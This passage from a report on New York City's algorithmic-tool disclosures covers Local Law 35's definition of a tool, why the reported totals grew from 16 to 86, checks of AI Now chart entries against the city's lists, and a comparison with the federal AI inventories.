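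A later mayor could revoke the order, but a law would bind every administration. In January 2020 the NYCLU urged the Council to require broad disclosure from all agencies. The Council passed a reporting requirement in 2021, which became Local Law 35 of 2022. Each year, agencies must describe how and why they use each algorithmic tool, what data it uses and any vendor's role.

The city's first list came out before the law took effect. *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting Implementing Executive Order 50 (2019)*, written by Thamkittikasem as acting algorithms officer, named 16 tools that agencies had used in 2020. In April 2019, Thamkittikasem had told the Council that the city did not plan to list its systems.

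### What the law counts

The city's latest report, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), breaks the law's definition of an algorithmic tool into three tests:

1. **Data analysis:** the tool uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method.
2. **Decision-making:** it makes decisions about policies and their implementation, or helps officials make them.
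3. **Public impact:** those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

A tool that fails any of these tests is left off the list. The office gives agencies the example of an online application form for a benefit whose eligibility rules come from state law. The form passes the second and third tests because it helps decide who gets the benefit, but it fails the first because it only applies preset criteria.

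Systems covered by that exclusion can do real harm. If a programmer enters an income limit of $20,000 instead of $25,000, the form will wrongly turn away every applicant whose income falls between the two, however simple the software is. Both Local Law 49 and the advocates' definition of an ADS would have covered the form.

The third test, by contrast, is easy to pass, because the office treats generating information for the public as a material impact. The Department of Environmental Protection therefore reported that it had once used Google's Gemini to help draw an icon for a noise app, and the Mayor's Office that it had used Photoshop to blur logos on T-shirts for the city's television channels.

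Agencies also seem to apply the first test unevenly. The public schools report a calculation that averages observers' ratings of teachers, using weights set through collective bargaining. That looks much more like preset criteria than machine learning.

### Why the totals are a poor measure of growth

The table combines the first list, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* for 2021 and the figures in the latest report.

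| Year of use | Tools reported | Agencies reporting any | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 9 | Executive Order 50, high-priority tools only |
| 2021 | 21 | 11 | Executive Order 50, high-priority tools only |
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | Local Law 35 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | Local Law 35 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | Local Law 35 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | Local Law 35 |

The city's report for 2025, published in March 2026, listed a record 86 tools. Much of the increase came from changes in what agencies reported, though some of it was real, since several agencies first used Microsoft's Copilot assistant that year.

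For 2020 and 2021, the city asked only for "high-priority" tools, which used AI or machine learning or handled personal information. Local Law 35 has no such limit. Some tools were listed late even when the rules stayed the same. The 2021 list had five more tools than the 2020 list. Three were new fire department tools for managing ambulances and emergency calls. The other two were the medical examiner's DNA software, in use since January 2017, and the Department of Investigation's face recognition, in use since March 2019.

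The health department reported one tool for 2021 and 16 for 2023, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024). The department accounts for 15 of the 25 tools the city added over those two years. Many of its entries in the latest report are laboratory programs that compare germ genomes to trace outbreaks, and three of those date from 2017.

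The agencies included in the reports also changed. The comptroller's office first took part in the report for 2025 and added two tools, including Google Translate, which it had used since 2014. Health + Hospitals, the public hospital system, reported a tool for 2023 but does not appear in the table for 2025. The transportation department reported no tools for 2021 or 2023, but for 2025 it listed its system for adjusting traffic lights in midtown Manhattan, which it had used since 2011.

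Government Technology nevertheless wrote that the number of reported tools had "surged from eight to 46" in a decade. New York had no official list ten years earlier, so the eight presumably comes from the start dates of tools on the 2023 list. That count would leave out any tools the city had stopped using by 2023.

### Seven chart entries checked

The official lists are still the best available check on the AI Now chart. The table compares seven of the chart's known entries with those lists, mainly with their detailed entries for 2021 and 2025.

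| Chart entry | Closest tool in the city's reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning students to schools | MySchools, in use since August 2018 | Listed from the start |
| Assessing possible child neglect | Severe Harm Predictive Model, since May 2018 | Listed from the start |
| Prioritizing fire inspections | ALARM, since November 2019 | Listed, but FireCast is absent |
| Analyzing DNA | STRmix, since January 2017 | Missing for 2020, listed for 2021; older software retired |
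| Predicting landlord harassment | Tenant Harassment Risk Model, since October 2025 | Listed for 2025 |
| Predictive policing | None | Missing |
| Determining Medicaid eligibility | None | Missing, probably excluded |

The chart's child welfare entry is better supported now than it was in 2019, when AI Now's own experts seemed unsure whether the Administration for Children's Services was already using predictive tools. The agency had been using its severe harm model for almost a year when the chart came out. The model estimates which children in open investigations are most likely to suffer serious abuse. A quality assurance unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores, about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 a year. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the agency says the model does not guide decisions about services for a family.

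In 2023 the agency began using a later model that came closer to such decisions by recommending low-risk investigations for early closing. Deputy directors saw the recommendations and discussed them with caseworkers, who did not know that a machine learning model had produced them. The agency said this was to avoid biasing the caseworkers' decisions. The model does not appear in the report for 2025.

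The city now lists ALARM for fire inspections, which gives buildings a risk score from one to nine. ALARM started seven months after AI Now released the chart and probably replaced FireCast. The reports have no entry for a system for funding neighborhood fire departments, another use that The Verge found in the chart.

The medical examiner was already using STRmix to interpret mixed DNA samples when the chart came out, so the chart's DNA entry could have been current even though the city had retired its older, disputed program.

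The landlord entry is harder to match to the city's reports. The housing department built the Tenant Harassment Risk Model, and the city's Public Engagement Unit first used it six and a half years after the chart's release. AI Now may have listed a forerunner or a planned system, or the city's earlier reports may have left one out. The current model scores buildings from 0 to 100 using data such as violations, complaints and eviction filings. Staff then knock on tenants' doors to offer help.

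The police department named the same three tools for 2021 and 2025: face recognition, the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and Patternizr, which looks for crimes that may be connected. None forecasts where crime will happen. The department may have dropped its forecasting system, judged it outside the definition or withheld it, and the reports don't show which. In 2019 the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund had also cited the chart when discussing license plate readers and social media monitoring. Neither is among the three tools, although the technology office's instructions use a license plate reader as an example of one type of algorithm.

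A likelier explanation for the absence of Medicaid eligibility is that AI Now and the city had different rules for what to include. If the chart's entry meant software that only applies the program's legal criteria, that software would fail the data analysis test, just like the benefit form.

A tool's absence from the official lists is weak evidence that the chart was wrong. The Department of Probation reported no tools for 2020, 2021, 2023 or 2025, although the Legal Aid Society had described the department's risk score for young people in 2019. The Department of Social Services, by contrast, reports a points-based questionnaire used to decide which families get extra help to avoid homelessness.

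According to the start dates in the report for 2021, 15 of its 21 tools were already in use when AI Now released the chart. They include ShotSpotter, two ambulance algorithms and a tool for deciding where to house people in jail, none of which appears in the published descriptions of the chart. The health department had also been scanning Yelp and Twitter for food poisoning complaints since November 2016, which answers Richardson's question about its use of social media.

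### Critics, improvements and other lists

In March 2021, the NY Daily News article *The software behind the curtain* called the city's first list "woefully incomplete". The two older tools that turned up the following year support that criticism. Thamkittikasem's report had promised "unprecedented transparency". That description was also fair, since the city had never published such a list before.

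The city has since expanded the entries. For 2023 it asked agencies for four new pieces of information and released the results as a public, downloadable data file. In the summer of 2025 the technology office held four feedback sessions at Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, how often they used each tool, and how far the tool could act without an employee. The last answer is especially useful because it distinguishes scores that staff can ignore from those that take effect automatically.

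However, agencies still write their own entries and can leave gaps. All three police entries for 2025 omit how often the department uses the tool. The fire and investigation departments report face recognition but do not name the vendors, citing confidentiality agreements. According to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), New York has "not historically been a beacon of transparency" about its technology.

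Outside groups have continued to compile their own lists. Lipton started a database for MuckRock and a Rutgers University institute that covered known uses by local and federal agencies, along with related policies and court cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* identified at least 29 systems in the city, after 14 months of research and more than 20 records requests.

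New York State's official inventory has had problems similar to the city's. In an April 2025 audit, the state comptroller predicted that the inventory would miss some uses of AI, partly because of "non-existent training", New York Focus reported.

### The federal inventories

The federal record is much larger. According to Das, Vashistha and colleagues' *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), a 2020 census of 142 agencies found 157 AI uses at 64 of them. Later federal inventories contained 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. These totals are not directly comparable with New York's. For 2025, federal agencies reported common commercial AI in a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot without describing individual uses. New York, by contrast, counts an agency's use of Copilot as a tool.

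To follow systems from one year to the next, the researchers had to match entries across inventories that had no lasting identification numbers. They first paired entries with matching numbers or titles. Software then suggested more matches based on similar titles and descriptions, and one researcher checked the most likely ones. This linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025.

In 2024, agencies classified 272 of those uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 of the 272 fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so agencies did not have to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies labeled 28 of the 44 "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18. They put the other 16 in a category for uses they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Agencies had to justify that label, but the Justice Department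 used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the category.

Some of these changes may have been correct, but the classifications were inconsistent. Two Justice Department offices listed PATTERN, which scores people's risk of reoffending, but only one classified it as high-impact.

Agencies also replaced earlier answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs stated for nearly all its 2024 entries whether the system used personal information. In 2025, it left that question blank for all 159 entries that required an answer. The Justice Department did the reverse. Das and colleagues compare the inventories to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over. They recommend permanent identifiers, saved versions and a reason for every reclassification.

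New York's reports have changed in similar ways. The severe harm model now has a different name and predicts abuse over 24 months instead of 18. The fire department dated its algorithm for choosing hospitals to March 2007 in one report and December 2020 in another. The school matching entries for 2020 and 2021 included the system's option to reserve a share of seats for students from low-income families. The 2025 entry omits this option, although anyone checking whether the match is fair would need to know about it.
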